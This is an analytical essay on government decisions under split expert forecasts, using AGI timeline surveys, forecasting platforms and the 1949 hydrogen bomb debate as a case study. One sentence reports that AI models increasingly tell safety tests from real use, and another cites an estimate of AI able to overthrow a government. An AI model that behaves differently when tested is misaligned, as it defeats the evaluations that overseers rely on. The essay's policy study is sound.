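# How governments act when expert forecasts of transformative technology are split

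## What the problem is and which cases can inform it

Governments often have to set policy for a new technology before experts agree on when it will arrive or what it will do. The problem is hardest with a transformative technology, one expected to change the economy, warfare or society as much as electricity or nuclear weapons did. Preparing for it is slow and expensive, but being unprepared may be far worse. Equally qualified experts can give a minister arrival dates that are decades apart.

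AI is in this position now. Most of the forecasts concern artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most economically valuable work at or above human level, though forecasters define it differently. At the early end is Paul Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center and recently joined OpenAI's board. In Patel's interview *Paul Christiano* (2026), he estimates a one in three chance that, if nobody slows development, an AI able to overthrow the government will exist within a year. At the late end, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that the median member of its expert panel gives AGI an 80% chance of coming before 2100 and, if it does come, expects it in 2050. The institute uses a demanding definition of AGI, under which the system must outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least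 90% of the useful tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the human's cost.

Ministers cannot put off decisions about AI in workplaces and public services until the experts agree, because firms are already adopting it. Régis, Tiedrich and Bérubé (2026) point out in *How can policymakers manage AI risks under uncertainty?* that the share of firms using AI in OECD countries rose from 8.7% in 2023 to 20.2% in 2025.

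In forecasting, a timeline is an estimate of when a capability will arrive. A good one gives probabilities by year, because a single date leaves out most of what the forecaster believes. In Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, the philosopher Toby Ord gives the example of Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher known for early dates. Kokotajlo published a distribution for the arrival of AI that matches top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. It peaks in 2028, but he put only a 27% chance on arrival by then. His median was 2030, and he put a 10% chance on arrival after 2050.

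### Whose majority?

A majority forecast is what most of a named group of experts expected at the time, and a minority forecast is what a smaller part of that group expected. The group must be named because the same forecast can be a majority view in one group and a minority view in another. AGI by 2030 is a minority forecast on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel, whose median member sees only a one in four chance of AGI by 2039, even assuming it comes this century. The 2030 forecast is common among the heads of the leading AI companies. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, count some of these executives among the credible forecasters who expect AGI within one to four years.

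Predictions by company heads are developer claims, meaning forecasts by the people or companies building the technology. Developers know things that outsiders do not, but they also have something to sell. An adviser can also turn to superforecasters, people with a proven record of accurate forecasts on short-run questions who are usually not specialists in the subject. Another source is a forecasting platform, a website or market that combines many people's probabilities on questions that are later scored. Combining several forecasts into one by a stated rule, such as the median or the average, is called pooling. Somebody still has to decide whose forecasts to include.

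The choice of which group to listen to would already have changed how much AI progress a government planned for by 2026. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored several groups' forecasts against 18 months of AI progress. Superforecasters and the general public had underestimated it the most. AI experts had also underestimated it, but by less, while company leaders had mostly been a little too optimistic. These 18 months of benchmark results cannot settle who is right about AGI, which is a much longer-term and vaguer question.

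Sometimes a survey covers a large and respectable group whose expertise lies in another field. The Council on Foreign Relations' *CFR Surveyed 350 Experts About AI's Future. Here Are the Takeaways* reports the views of foreign policy specialists. Of these, 46% expected that only a few actors would be able to build the most advanced AI in 2035, and 54% expected that dozens of states and other groups would be able to. The outcome depends largely on whether building such systems will stay expensive. That is a question about chips, data and algorithms, so a 54% majority of foreign policy specialists is weak support for a policy that relies on their forecast.

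Even a solid majority of experts does not settle what a government should do. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* gives the example of an aeroplane that 30% of experts think will explode and 70% think will not. Nobody sensible would board it just because the experts have reached no consensus. The comparison is a little too simple, since a passenger can easily take another flight, while a government that holds back a useful technology may give up a great deal. Still, a minority forecast can decide the matter when the harm it describes is large enough.

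Conversely, people who disagree about dates sometimes agree about policy. Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, brought Kokotajlo together with Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind whose median forecast for full automation is 2040. Erdil gave around a 20% chance of AI more competent than any human expert before 2029, and Kokotajlo gave more than 50%. By Patel's account, they agreed that this difference was not huge and that either probability was high enough to require a sensible plan.

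### The two errors

Suppose some experts warn that a technology will arrive by a certain date and urge the government to prepare. The government either acts or waits, and the technology either arrives as forecast or does not.

| | The technology arrived as forecast | It did not arrive as forecast |
|---|---|---|
| **The government acted** | The preparation met a real need | Overreaction: the government paid for measures it turned out not to need |
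| **The government waited** | Underreaction: the measures came too late or not at all | Waiting saved the cost of the measures |

Overreaction means acting earlier or more heavily than the outcome turned out to need, and underreaction means acting later or more weakly, with the losses that follow in each case. Both are matters of degree, which the table doesn't show. A government can prepare for a technology that does arrive and still overreact by banning what it only needed to inspect. It can also act and still underreact, for example by setting up a committee when it needed a stockpile.

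Real events are hard to sort into the four cells for two reasons. First, a successful precaution removes the evidence that it was needed. If a government hears that a technology will cause accidents, imposes safety rules and then sees no accidents, the record looks much the same as if the warning had been false. Second, forecasts influence what they predict. Sarma and colleagues cite Moore's Law, which began as an observation about progress in computer chips and became a schedule that the whole industry tried to keep. A technology may arrive on time partly because enough investors believed the forecast.

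### Bad decisions and bad outcomes

The table sorts decisions by their outcomes. It cannot show whether a decision was good, because the people who made it did not know how it would turn out.

If a disaster has a 10% chance of happening and would cost $300 million, the expected loss is $30 million, so a government is clearly right to spend $10 million on a precaution that fully prevents it. But nine times in ten the disaster would not have happened anyway, and the money will look wasted. A government that faced ten separate risks of this kind and took the precaution each time would spend $100 million and on average avoid one loss of $300 million. There is also about a 35% chance (0.9 multiplied by itself ten times) that none of the ten disasters would have happened, in which case all ten correct decisions would look like overreactions.

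Precaution can also cost more than it is worth. If the disaster would cost only $50 million, a one-in-ten chance of it is an expected loss of $5 million, and spending the same $10 million on precaution is a bad decision. It is still a bad decision if the disaster happens and people praise the official who prepared for it.

People find this separation hard to maintain. In *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, Baron and Hershey (1988) described medical decisions and gambles to subjects, along with the results, and asked them to rate the quality of the thinking behind each decision. The subjects understood that they had all the relevant information the decision-maker had had, so the result should have made no difference, but they rated the same decision higher when it had turned out well. The first of these experiments had only 20 participants, but a pre-registered replication with 692, *Outcomes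 Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (2023), found the same effect. Once people know what happened, they also tend to believe that it was predictable all along. To judge a past government fairly, we therefore have to ask what its advisers could have known when it decided, including how confident the dissenters were and what reasons they gave.

### The evidence dilemma

The example assumed that someone knew the 10% figure. Régis and colleagues distinguish risk, where we can estimate how likely an event is and how bad it would be, from uncertainty, where one or both of these cannot be estimated reliably. Much of AI policy falls under uncertainty. For instance, AI systems can clearly help with some kinds of cyberattack, but nobody can work out from this how many more attacks an economy will suffer.

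Waiting for better evidence is the natural response and often the correct one, but the evidence may arrive too late to use. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), a scientific assessment that governments commissioned after a summit in 2023, called this the "evidence dilemma". Early measures may prove ineffective or unnecessary, while waiting for stronger evidence may leave society unprepared or make protection impossible. The second edition, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), gives a stronger warning about haste, stating that early interventions may be harmful and that ineffective ones may become entrenched. Because both acting early and waiting carry real risks, the dilemma is not in itself an argument for acting early.

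The severity of the dilemma depends on lead time, the time between deciding on a protective measure and having it work. If a measure takes five years and convincing proof appears two years before the technology does, a government that waits for the proof will be unprotected for three years. If the measure takes only six months, the government can wait for proof and still be ready in time. Sarma and colleagues mention unemployment insurance and retraining schemes, which take years of legislative and administrative work, so a government that starts on them when layoffs begin will be late.

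Ord thinks it very unlikely that the uncertainty about AI will be resolved before the events themselves, and by then only the bluntest responses will remain, so waiting means settling for those. He compares an official who picks the most comfortable of the credible forecasts to a mayor who hears that the nearby volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year and carries on as if it will not. Sarma and colleagues also reject waiting for consensus, since the disagreement may last until the technology has developed far enough to settle it. Meanwhile, some of the evidence is getting harder to collect. Bengio and colleagues report that AI models now distinguish safety tests from real use more often, so a dangerous ability could escape notice before release.

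Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, add the political objection that too high a standard of proof leads governments to neglect some risks systematically. Industries have exploited this before, when calls for more evidence helped to delay action on tobacco in the 1960s and on fossil fuels in the 1980s. A demand for evidence can also be sincere, and both examples come from people arguing for regulation. *Pitfalls* also proposes that regulation should first aim to get risks identified and studied. This proposal holds despite those doubts, because it shortens the wait for evidence without assuming what the evidence will show.

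Another partial solution is for a government to name in advance an observable event, or trigger, that will prompt it to review or change a policy. Some of the early warning systems in the 2025 report work this way, with new evidence triggering specific protective measures. A trigger helps only if the event comes early enough to leave the full lead time.

### Which cases qualify, and how they mislead

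Nobody can place AGI forecasts in the table yet because the outcome is unknown. Past technologies can stand in for AGI if they meet three conditions. First, records from the time must show a real split among experts, because otherwise the government had no majority or minority to follow. Second, a government must have made a decision on a known date, so that we can separate what its advisers knew then from what people learned later. Third, the outcome must be clear enough to tell which error, if any, the government made.

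Each condition favours some kinds of case over others. A split is not documented if the dissent stayed in conversation or in files that are still secret. Governments often wait without ever making a decision, so their inaction has no date, and the cases of waiting that do qualify tend to be those where someone formally rejected or postponed a proposal. Requiring a clear outcome favours sudden events over slow ones. The harms of overreaction are especially easy to miss because, as Sarma and colleagues observe, no one can count the innovations that researchers never pursued.

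The famous cases are also a biased sample. People remember a case because somebody was dramatically wrong, and a lone dissenter who turned out to be right makes a better story than the many who turned out to be wrong. Cases where a government prepared sensibly and nothing much happened leave few records and attract few historians. Suppose experts split 100 times and the minority was right 10 times. If historians wrote up 8 of those 10 cases and only 9 of the other 90, a reader would find 17 cases and conclude that the minority is right almost half the time, when the true rate is one in ten.

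A handful of well-known cases cannot show how often dissenters are right, or whether governments err more by haste or by delay. Sarma and colleagues also regard AGI as unprecedented and historical analogies for it as of limited value. But even an atypical case can show how a particular decision went, including what the dissenters had actually claimed, whether anyone told the minister, how long the protective measure took to build and what it cost.

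## Finding out what the experts disagree about

Two experts who give different dates may not disagree about the future. Sarma and colleagues give the example of a computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045. Both could be right, because one is forecasting when a system will first exist and the other when it will change the labour market. An adviser who averaged the two and told the minister to expect AGI in about 2037 would be giving a date that neither expert believes in.

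Experts can disagree because they define the technology differently, have seen different evidence, have different models of how progress works, or want different things. Each kind of disagreement calls for a different response.

| What differs | How to recognise it | What it calls for |
|---|---|---|
| Definitions | The forecasts move together once everyone answers the same written question | Rewording the question |
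| Evidence | The forecasts move together once everyone has seen the same data | Sharing the data |
| Models of progress | The gap remains, and the experts expect different results from some future observation | A test |
| Values | The experts recommend different actions even when they assume the same forecast | A political choice |

Suppose one expert expects a technology in 2030 and another expects it in 2050. A government adviser writes down exactly what has to exist, who has to be able to use it and at what cost, and asks both again. The second expert had been thinking of widespread use, and now says 2042. Then the two exchange their data, and the second expert, who had not seen some recent test results, moves to 2038. Wording accounted for eight of the original twenty years and evidence for four. The other eight probably come from different ideas of how progress works, so the adviser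 asks each expert to name something they expect to see in the next year or two that the other does not, which would give the government a test. If they can't, only the technology's arrival may settle the disagreement, and the government has to plan for both dates.

The adviser also asks each expert what the government should do if the other is right about the date. If they still recommend different things, better forecasting will not settle their disagreement. The question is useful even when the dispute sounds purely technical, because someone who hates a weapon may find it easier to say that it won't work than that nobody should build it. Supporters of the American hydrogen bomb suspected its opponents of doing this.

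### The hydrogen bomb, October 1949 to January 1950

On 23 September 1949 President Truman announced that the Soviet Union had exploded an atomic bomb. Several American scientists and officials wanted to respond by building a far more powerful weapon, called the "Super". An atomic bomb gets its energy by splitting heavy atoms (fission). In the Super, or hydrogen bomb, a fission bomb would ignite deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen, whose atoms would fuse and release perhaps a thousand times as much energy. The physicist Herbert York recounted in *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb* (1975) that theorists had already studied the idea for seven years without practical result.

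The physicist Edward Teller had been the leading advocate of a hydrogen bomb for years. Ernest Lawrence and Luis Alvarez at Berkeley joined him, as did Senator Brien McMahon, who chaired the congressional committee on atomic energy. The main supporter inside the government was Lewis Strauss, one of the five members of the Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian agency in charge of nuclear weapons development. In early October Strauss proposed an effort as large, if necessary, as the one that had produced the first atomic bombs. The Commission consulted its General Advisory Committee, nine scientists chaired by J. Robert Oppenheimer, the wartime director of the Los Alamos weapons laboratory. Eight of the nine met on 29 and 30 October, and none would endorse a high-priority programme.

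They did not base this on a prediction that the bomb would fail. Oppenheimer (1949) reported in *General Advisory Committee's Majority and Minority Reports on Building the H-Bomb* that the committee could not give odds for any particular design, but that "an imaginative and concerted attack" had a better than even chance of producing the weapon within five years. The members agreed that only building and exploding a device would show whether it worked. All eight hoped the world could avoid the weapon and thought it wrong to commit to an all-out effort at that moment.

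The members split over the terms on which the United States should renounce the super bomb. Six of them, including Oppenheimer and the chemist James Conant, wanted an unconditional commitment and wrote that nobody should ever produce one. If the Soviet Union built and used the weapon anyway, they argued, the United States could retaliate to comparable effect with its large stock of atomic bombs. Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi condemned the weapon even more strongly, calling it "an evil thing considered in any light", but they tied renunciation to an invitation to other countries to make the same pledge. They thought American instruments would very probably detect a test by anyone who broke the pledge.

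The supporters of the bomb had nearly the same forecast as its opponents. Strauss (1949), in *Letter to President Harry S Truman*, put the chance of success at better than 50-50 and the time needed at about two years. Lilienthal (1949), the Commission's chairman, told Truman in *Development of a “Super” Bomb* that all five commissioners accepted that the odds were better than even and that development would probably take at least three years. McMahon was the most optimistic. In *Chairman of the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy (McMahon) to President Truman*, he thought success highly probable and possible by early 1952, and he suspected that the opponents' five-year figure was meant to dampen urgency.

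The suspicion was unfair, because the first American superbomb exploded well within the forecast period, on 1 November 1952, three years and two days after the committee finished its meeting. The Commission's three-year minimum was almost exactly right, while the two advocates' predictions were too early, Strauss's by about a year and McMahon's by some months. York, answering later versions of the same charge, argues that the committee could hardly have given a more positive estimate with what anyone knew in 1949.

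### Sorting the dispute

With the forecast out of the way, the rest of the quarrel separates fairly well into the four kinds.

Part of the disagreement was about the question itself. The Commission had asked about an immediate all-out effort, and the majority answered that the weapon should never exist, which is a much broader claim. Time's *THE OPPENHEIMER CASE* reports that at the 1954 hearing on his security clearance, Oppenheimer said the committee's opposition could not be unqualified and permanent, then conceded that the text opposed the programme itself and not only a crash version. On the other side, the Joint Chiefs of Staff (1949) stressed the need to find out whether a thermonuclear explosion was feasible. The committee already supported research on the "booster", a device that uses a little fusion fuel to make a fission bomb more efficient, so a question about further research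 might have drawn more agreement than one about an all-out effort. Rewording the question would have had a limited effect, though, because the committee believed that nobody could establish feasibility without building the weapon.

Other parts of the disagreement were about evidence. In its memorandum of 9 November, the Commission warned that as few as ten superbombs might dangerously pollute the atmosphere, and said it hoped to have a tentative answer soon. By 25 November Strauss could tell Truman that new studies put the number at many hundreds. Strauss was an interested party, but the episode shows how quickly calculation can narrow this kind of disagreement. Fermi and Rabi's confidence about detecting foreign tests could also be checked. McMahon had heard that distant instruments would not register the residue of a fusion explosion, while the Commission believed it could detect a first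 Soviet test.

The disagreement about Soviet behaviour was harder. The committee's majority hoped that American restraint would set an example. The Joint Chiefs replied that a unilateral decision not to build the bomb would not stop anyone else, and that sole Soviet possession would be "intolerable". Commissioner Gordon Dean feared handing the Soviet Union a monopoly. The United States could have tested these rival views by approaching the Soviet government, as Fermi and Rabi's pledge would have done. Dean and Strauss, who were willing to build the bomb, proposed in the Commission's memorandum to reopen arms control talks through secret channels and go ahead if the talks failed. So people on both sides had suggested approaching Moscow before building the bomb, although Strauss left the idea out of his own letter two weeks later.

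Finally, the majority objected on moral grounds, warning that the Super might become a weapon of genocide. McMahon saw no moral difference between one large explosion and many smaller ones that did the same damage, and pointed out that a single fire raid on Tokyo had killed more people than the Hiroshima bomb. He also accused the opponents of being inconsistent when they called the weapon both uniquely terrible and militarily doubtful. The two claims are compatible, because a bomb can be unmatched at destroying cities and still add little to an arsenal that can already destroy them, particularly when, as McMahon acknowledged, opponents could find only two or three Soviet cities large enough to need it. But his argument about Tokyo is serious, and no experiment could have answered it.

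### How Truman decided

Three commissioners, including Lilienthal, advised against developing the bomb at that time. Truman then appointed a committee of Lilienthal, Secretary of Defense Louis Johnson and Secretary of State Dean Acheson. McGeorge Bundy, a former national security adviser to Presidents Kennedy and Johnson, reconstructed what followed in The New York Review of Books in 1982. The committee's first session was so heated that Acheson gave up on joint meetings and went back and forth between the other two. Louis Johnson meanwhile sent the Joint Chiefs' paper directly to Truman, who by 19 January thought it "made good sense". Newspapers had begun to write about the bomb, and Truman wanted to decide before a public debate started.

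On 31 January the three men jointly recommended to Truman that he go ahead. The meeting lasted seven minutes. According to Acheson's assistant, who probably heard it from Acheson, Truman asked whether the Russians could do it, everyone nodded, and Truman said that in that case there was no choice.

Hardly anyone had disputed that the Soviet Union could build the bomb. The Commission had told Truman in November that the Russians could probably do it in about the same time as the Americans. The experts had argued about whether the Soviet government would hold back if the United States did, and how much harm would follow if it did not. Truman got a unanimous answer that the Soviets could build the bomb, and took it as settling those two questions as well.

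Bundy complains that nobody offered Truman a ban on thermonuclear tests, which he thinks was only a short step from what Fermi and Rabi had proposed. The Commission's memorandum contained the elements of such a ban, but nobody connected them for Truman. One sentence gave the two physicists' condition that the Soviet Union make the same pledge, and a separate list included the judgment that the United States could probably detect a Soviet test. McMahon may well have given the idea its fullest discussion in any letter to Truman, and he dismissed it as "a mere paper pledge".

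In public, Truman said only that the Commission would "continue its work" on all atomic weapons, including the hydrogen bomb (Truman Library, *Statement by the President on the Hydrogen Bomb*, 1950). He wrote to Lilienthal the same day, ordering an assessment of technical feasibility and leaving the scale and pace of the effort to the Commission and the Defense Department (Truman, *Page 4 from Truman. Papers of Harry S Truman. President's Secretary's Files*, 1950). In March, a further, secret order called for an all-out effort.

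### Would waiting have cost much?

Nobody yet knew how to make the bomb work. *Atomic Shield*, Hewlett and Duncan's official history of the Commission, describes declining prospects for the Super at Los Alamos in the months after Truman's order. In 1951, Teller and the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam found an arrangement in which a small fission explosion could ignite a fusion explosion of any size. Oppenheimer testified in 1954 that the committee would have written in a different tone had it known in 1949 what it knew by early 1951. If he was right, the moral objection depended more on technical doubt than either annex indicates.

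York sets out the tests that followed:

| Date | Country | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 November 1952 | United States | "Mike", the first superbomb, 10 megatons |
| November 1952 | United States | "King", a very large fission bomb, 0.5 megatons |
| August 1953 | Soviet Union | A partly thermonuclear bomb of a few hundred kilotons, not a superbomb |
| 1 March 1954 | United States | "Bravo", 15 megatons, in a form that aircraft could readily carry |
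| November 1955 | Soviet Union | The first Soviet superbomb, a few megatons |

York then asks what would have happened if Truman had taken the committee's advice. In his worst plausible case, the Soviet Union ignores American restraint and tests its bombs on the same dates as in reality. The August 1953 explosion alarms Washington, which starts a crash programme. At the pace of the actual American programme, it would have produced a superbomb by April 1956. York thinks September 1955 would have been possible, because computers had improved and the booster work would have supplied data. The United States would have been at worst about five months behind the Soviet Union, when turning a prototype into a useful stockpile took years. It would also have had King and a much larger stock of fission bombs.

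York thinks the Soviet superbomb would more probably have come later, in 1957 or 1958, after the American one. In reality, the Mike test showed Soviet scientists that a much better design existed, and its fallout may have given them clues to it. York also sees a chance, well under 50 percent, that the delay would have allowed an agreement to avoid superbombs altogether. In the terms of the earlier table, he argues that the United States overreacted to a technology that arrived on time.

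Strauss held the opposite view, that a country that started only after a successful Russian test would have had no time to catch up. Bundy calls this "almost surely nonsense" and accepts York's technical case, but he objects on political grounds. A president who had renounced the bomb and then had to announce a Soviet breakthrough would have suffered enormous damage, and Bundy doubts that any president could have accepted the risk.

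A second objection is that the Soviet programme may have depended less on the American one than York thought. In a history of the early Soviet work, Goncharov traces the idea of using an atomic bomb to ignite fusion to a memo of September 1945, and holds that Soviet scientists developed many important ideas independently, though espionage helped them. This weakens York's claim that American restraint would have slowed the Soviet programme. It weakens the worst case less, because that case already assumes the programme was not slowed at all.

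York also had the test dates, which Truman lacked. In November 1949 Strauss had warned Truman that a Soviet project might already be well along. York's argument is strong evidence that waiting would have been safe, but much weaker evidence that Truman should have known it. Bundy's verdict, which seems right, is that Truman chose correctly on the issue as his advisers presented it, but that they had presented it too narrowly.

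### Taking the AI disagreement apart

The scientists of 1949 knew what a superbomb was, but experts forecasting AGI may mean different things by the term. In a report for the research organisation RAND, Sarma and colleagues list eight definitions of AGI and related ideas. Some describe what a system can do, such as matching a typical worker in most professions or automating AI research. Others describe its effects, such as a tenfold acceleration of economic growth. They recommend asking which of three stages a forecast refers to: the first existence of a capability, probably inside the company that built it; its use in ordinary products and workplaces; or measurable effects on the economy and security. These stages can be far apart. In American manufacturing, for example, productivity gains across the sector came two to four decades after factories first adopted electricity.

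Changing only the wording of a survey question can move the median answer by decades. In policy exercises held in 2024, participants' advice also varied greatly with how they defined AGI and how much time they thought they had.

Agreeing on definitions resolves only part of the disagreement. Sarma and colleagues report that people with similar training, in the same organisations and with the same data, often reach very different conclusions about timelines and risk. This is their judgement from reviewing the literature. The closest thing to experimental evidence they cite is a forecasting tournament in which superforecasters and subject experts still disagreed substantially about AI risk after months of structured discussion. An adviser should expect clearer wording and shared data to narrow the gap between AI experts, but should plan for much of it to remain.

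Sarma and colleagues trace most of that remainder to three disputes. The central one, in their view, is whether existing methods will reach AGI if developers keep adding computing power and data. Those who think so point to "scaling laws", the regular improvement of models as these inputs grow, which has held over several orders of magnitude. Their critics expect scaling to run into limits. The computer scientist Yann LeCun argues that language models lack an internal model of the world and the capacity to plan, and that no amount of scaling will supply either. Developers may also run out of good human-written text between 2026 and 2032. Some critics go further and doubt that current systems could even help invent their successors.

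The best evidence would be whether the largest models, from training runs that cost $10 billion or more, can handle kinds of problem that are new to them, including long chains of steps and questions of cause and effect. Higher benchmark scores would not settle the disagreement, because both sides expect them. For the same reason, the unexpectedly fast benchmark progress that Todd documented counts against people who forecast slow progress but does not refute LeCun. Designing a test that both camps would accept is an unsolved problem, and government money could help with it.

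A second dispute concerns "takeoff", the speed at which AI would improve after reaching human level. Experts measure it differently. The philosopher Nick Bostrom uses the time from human-level to superintelligent AI. Paul Christiano defines a slow takeoff as one in which economic output doubles over a four-year period before it first doubles in a single year. Some experts expect steady gains that everyone can watch. Others expect AI systems to take over AI research and make years of progress in months. A third group expects shortages of hardware, data or ideas to slow progress. The evidence to watch is how much AI research the systems do themselves and whether progress speeds up as a result, since more automation may be needed just to keep the present pace. Much of this evidence already exists in AI companies' internal records, so governments could narrow the dispute by getting access to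 them.

The last dispute is about diffusion, or how fast AGI would change the economy once it existed. It has no good early test, because we would see rapid adoption with little visible effect on productivity both if AI were going to change the economy slowly and if a boom were a few years away. Even before a boom, productivity would probably lag, since firms usually have to reorganise before a new technology raises their productivity.

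Sarma and colleagues sort experts into types according to their answers. An individual expert often fits more than one type, but the types are useful for asking what would change someone's mind.

| Type of expert | Forecast | What should move it |
|---|---|---|
| Scaling maximalist, such as Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei | AGI in the late 2020s or early 2030s | Much larger training runs bring little improvement on new kinds of task |
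| Paradigm shift advocate who expects targeted inventions to be enough | AGI between the mid-2030s and the 2040s | Scaled-up models handle new tasks reliably without those inventions, or the inventions arrive and disappoint |
| Paradigm shift advocate who expects deep learning to hit fundamental limits | AGI in the 2050s or later | Existing methods master causal reasoning and long, unfamiliar problems |
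| Economic sceptic | Economic transformation in the 2040s or later, even if AGI comes early | Firms and public services quickly reorganise around AI, and national productivity rises |

### Normal technology or fast progress

The best-known economic sceptics are Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists whose 2025 essay, *AI as Normal Technology*, sets out their position. They count electricity as a normal technology too, so the term includes technologies with large effects. The strongest version of their case is that inventions transform an economy only after organisations rebuild themselves around them, and that a better invention does little to speed this up. A hospital that buys an excellent diagnostic system still needs a regulator's approval, clarity about who is liable for mistakes, and staff who have learned when to overrule it. Work in the physical world also needs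 robots and buildings. ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months, but signing up for a chatbot takes far less change than reorganising a hospital.

They can also point to evidence that AI can feel more useful than it is. In a randomised trial by the research group METR, experienced programmers worked 19% more slowly with the AI tools of early 2025 than without them, but believed they had worked 20% faster. A study of Danish workers found that AI had minimal effects on the labour market up to early 2024. Both studies cover tools that are now well out of date, so they are better evidence of how people misjudge new tools than of what AI can do today.

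Past technologies spread slowly, but the strongest argument for fast progress is that this history does not apply to AI. Factories were slow to electrify because people had to work out how to use electric motors, and the motors could not help them do it. An AI system that can do the work of engineers and managers could help with its own adoption. AI might also matter before it is widely adopted. AI companies can use their own systems for research with few of the obstacles that a hospital faces. If research then sped up sharply, as it does in *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues, very powerful systems could exist while the rest of the economy looked much as before. In that case, slow diffusion would give governments less warning.

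METR's measurements give this position some support. From 2019 to 2025, the length of tasks that AI agents could complete with 50% reliability, measured by how long they take a human professional, doubled about every seven months. By December 2025 it was almost five hours for a leading model. At the same rate, it would reach about forty hours, a full working week, after three more doublings, or 21 months. The inference from longer tasks to runaway research is weaker. It relies on models such as one by the researcher Tom Davidson, in which research accelerates greatly on the assumption that AI eventually automates most of the mental work involved. Sarma and colleagues note that the model's results depend mostly on uncertain figures for automation, and that nobody has systematically replicated the model.

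Economic sceptics rely on productivity studies of weak tools, which cannot show what much stronger ones would do, while the other side relies on tests of AI agents on software tasks, which reveal little about how fast a health service will change. An adviser can learn more by asking both sides to assume that in 2028 one company has a system that matches human professionals. The adviser can then ask what hospitals and tax offices would look like two years later, and what the company could have done on its own by then. An economic sceptic may say that the hospitals would hardly have changed but still be alarmed about the company. In that case the two experts agree about security policy and disagree about jobs.

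Some experts will agree on both questions and still want different policies. Sarma and colleagues observe that an official and a venture capitalist who accept identical forecasts may weigh security against innovation differently. McMahon and Oppenheimer likewise drew opposite conclusions from similar odds. When this happens, the adviser should tell the minister plainly, because choosing between security and innovation is the minister's job.

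## Weighing expert surveys and forecasting platforms

An adviser can put a well-defined question to a handful of experts in person, but has to use numbers that others collected to learn what a whole field expects. Those numbers depend on who answered, how the question was worded and how the answers were combined. Published forecasts for the arrival of something like AGI range from 2031 to 2116, and much of that range comes from how surveys and platforms work. Both methods now have a track record, at least on questions that resolve within a few years.

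### A survey with several answers

In October 2023, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers who had recently published in leading AI conferences and journals, the largest survey of its kind (*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, 2025). The combined answers gave a 10% chance that unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2027, and a 50% chance by 2047. When the question was about every occupation instead of every task, the answers gave a 10% chance by 2037 and a 50% chance by 2116.

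The forecast dates for when machines will beat people at every task and at every job are 69 years apart, though they should be close because a job is a collection of tasks. Grace and colleagues do not know why. Only the question about tasks included an instruction to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Before answering the question about occupations, people had also just estimated dates for truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and had thought of a job that would be among the last to be automated. Thinking hard about a job that is difficult to automate may well lead people to give a later date. Chance is an unlikely explanation, because the 2016 and 2022 surveys also had gaps of more than sixty years.

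The way the question was asked also affected the answers. Half the respondents gave a probability for each year on a list, and the other half gave a year for each of three probabilities (10%, 50% and 90%). For machines that beat humans at every task, those given probabilities put a 50% chance 17 years away, while those given years put it 34 years away. A headline could therefore cite the same survey for a date of 2040, 2047, 2057 or 2116.

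The 2047 date comes from an average of fitted curves and is not the date that a typical researcher gave. Each respondent supplied three pairs of a year and a probability. Grace and colleagues fitted a smooth curve to each person's three points, averaged the curves, and took the year in which the average reached 50%. With 1,714 answers the average is fairly precise, but the individual curves differ enormously. Grace and colleagues warn that the narrower margin of error in 2023 came from the larger sample and not from growing agreement.

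Expert opinion can also change quickly. The forecast date for all tasks barely moved between the 2016 survey (2061) and the 2022 survey (2060), but fourteen months later, after the launch of ChatGPT, it was 2047. This latest survey is now more than three years old and predates most of the AI progress that a government has to think about, so it is better evidence of how strongly wording affects experts' answers than of what researchers believe today.

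### A panel with a condition

The Forecasting Research Institute's standing panel is more up to date. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes 339 experts who answer a new set of questions every month. They include highly cited computer scientists, economists, technical staff at AI companies and policy specialists. Superforecasters and members of the public also take part. The experts spent a median of 44 minutes on each of the first three surveys and explained their reasoning in writing. Because the same people return, the institute can track how their views change. Most of the questions will eventually have a definite answer.

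In April and May 2026, the panel forecast an 80% chance of AGI before 2100, with a median date of 2050 if it does arrive by then. This implies a 40% chance by 2050 (half of 80%), not 50%, because the median applies only to futures in which AGI arrives this century.

| By | Chance, if AGI comes before 2100 | Overall chance |
|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |
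| 2100 | 100% | 80% |

If the overall chance rises steadily between 2050 and 2065, it reaches 50% in about 2057. The overall chances are approximate because they come from multiplying the median answers to two questions, and the median of the experts' individual products could differ somewhat. The superforecasters also gave 80%, with a conditional date of 2047.

The question's wording contains two further conditions. The Forecasting Research Institute asked for the probability that more than half of the panellists will agree that AGI exists, so the forecast depends partly on how readily they will acknowledge it. The system must also be commercially available, which excludes AGI that a company builds and keeps for its own research. A security ministry would care about that system more than any other. For such a ministry, 40% is probably too low an estimate of the chance that AGI will exist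 by 2050.

Forecasts of what panellists will say can also be misreported. In one of the panel's first surveys, the experts read descriptions of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress up to the end of 2030, and estimated what share of panellists would at that point choose each as the best match for actual progress. The estimates for the rapid scenario averaged 23%, which Murphy and colleagues originally presented as a 23% chance of rapid progress.

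The 23% figure was the share of panellists that the average expert expected to choose the rapid scenario, not the probability of rapid progress. An expert could be certain that progress will be moderate, expect 23% of colleagues to call it rapid anyway, and answer 23%. In the same way, a party that expects to win 23% of the vote does not have a 23% chance of winning the election. An expected share of votes equals a probability only if the voters are sure to be unanimous, whichever option they choose. Critics pointed out the error, and the institute corrected the text in December 2025, but copies with the old wording are still online.

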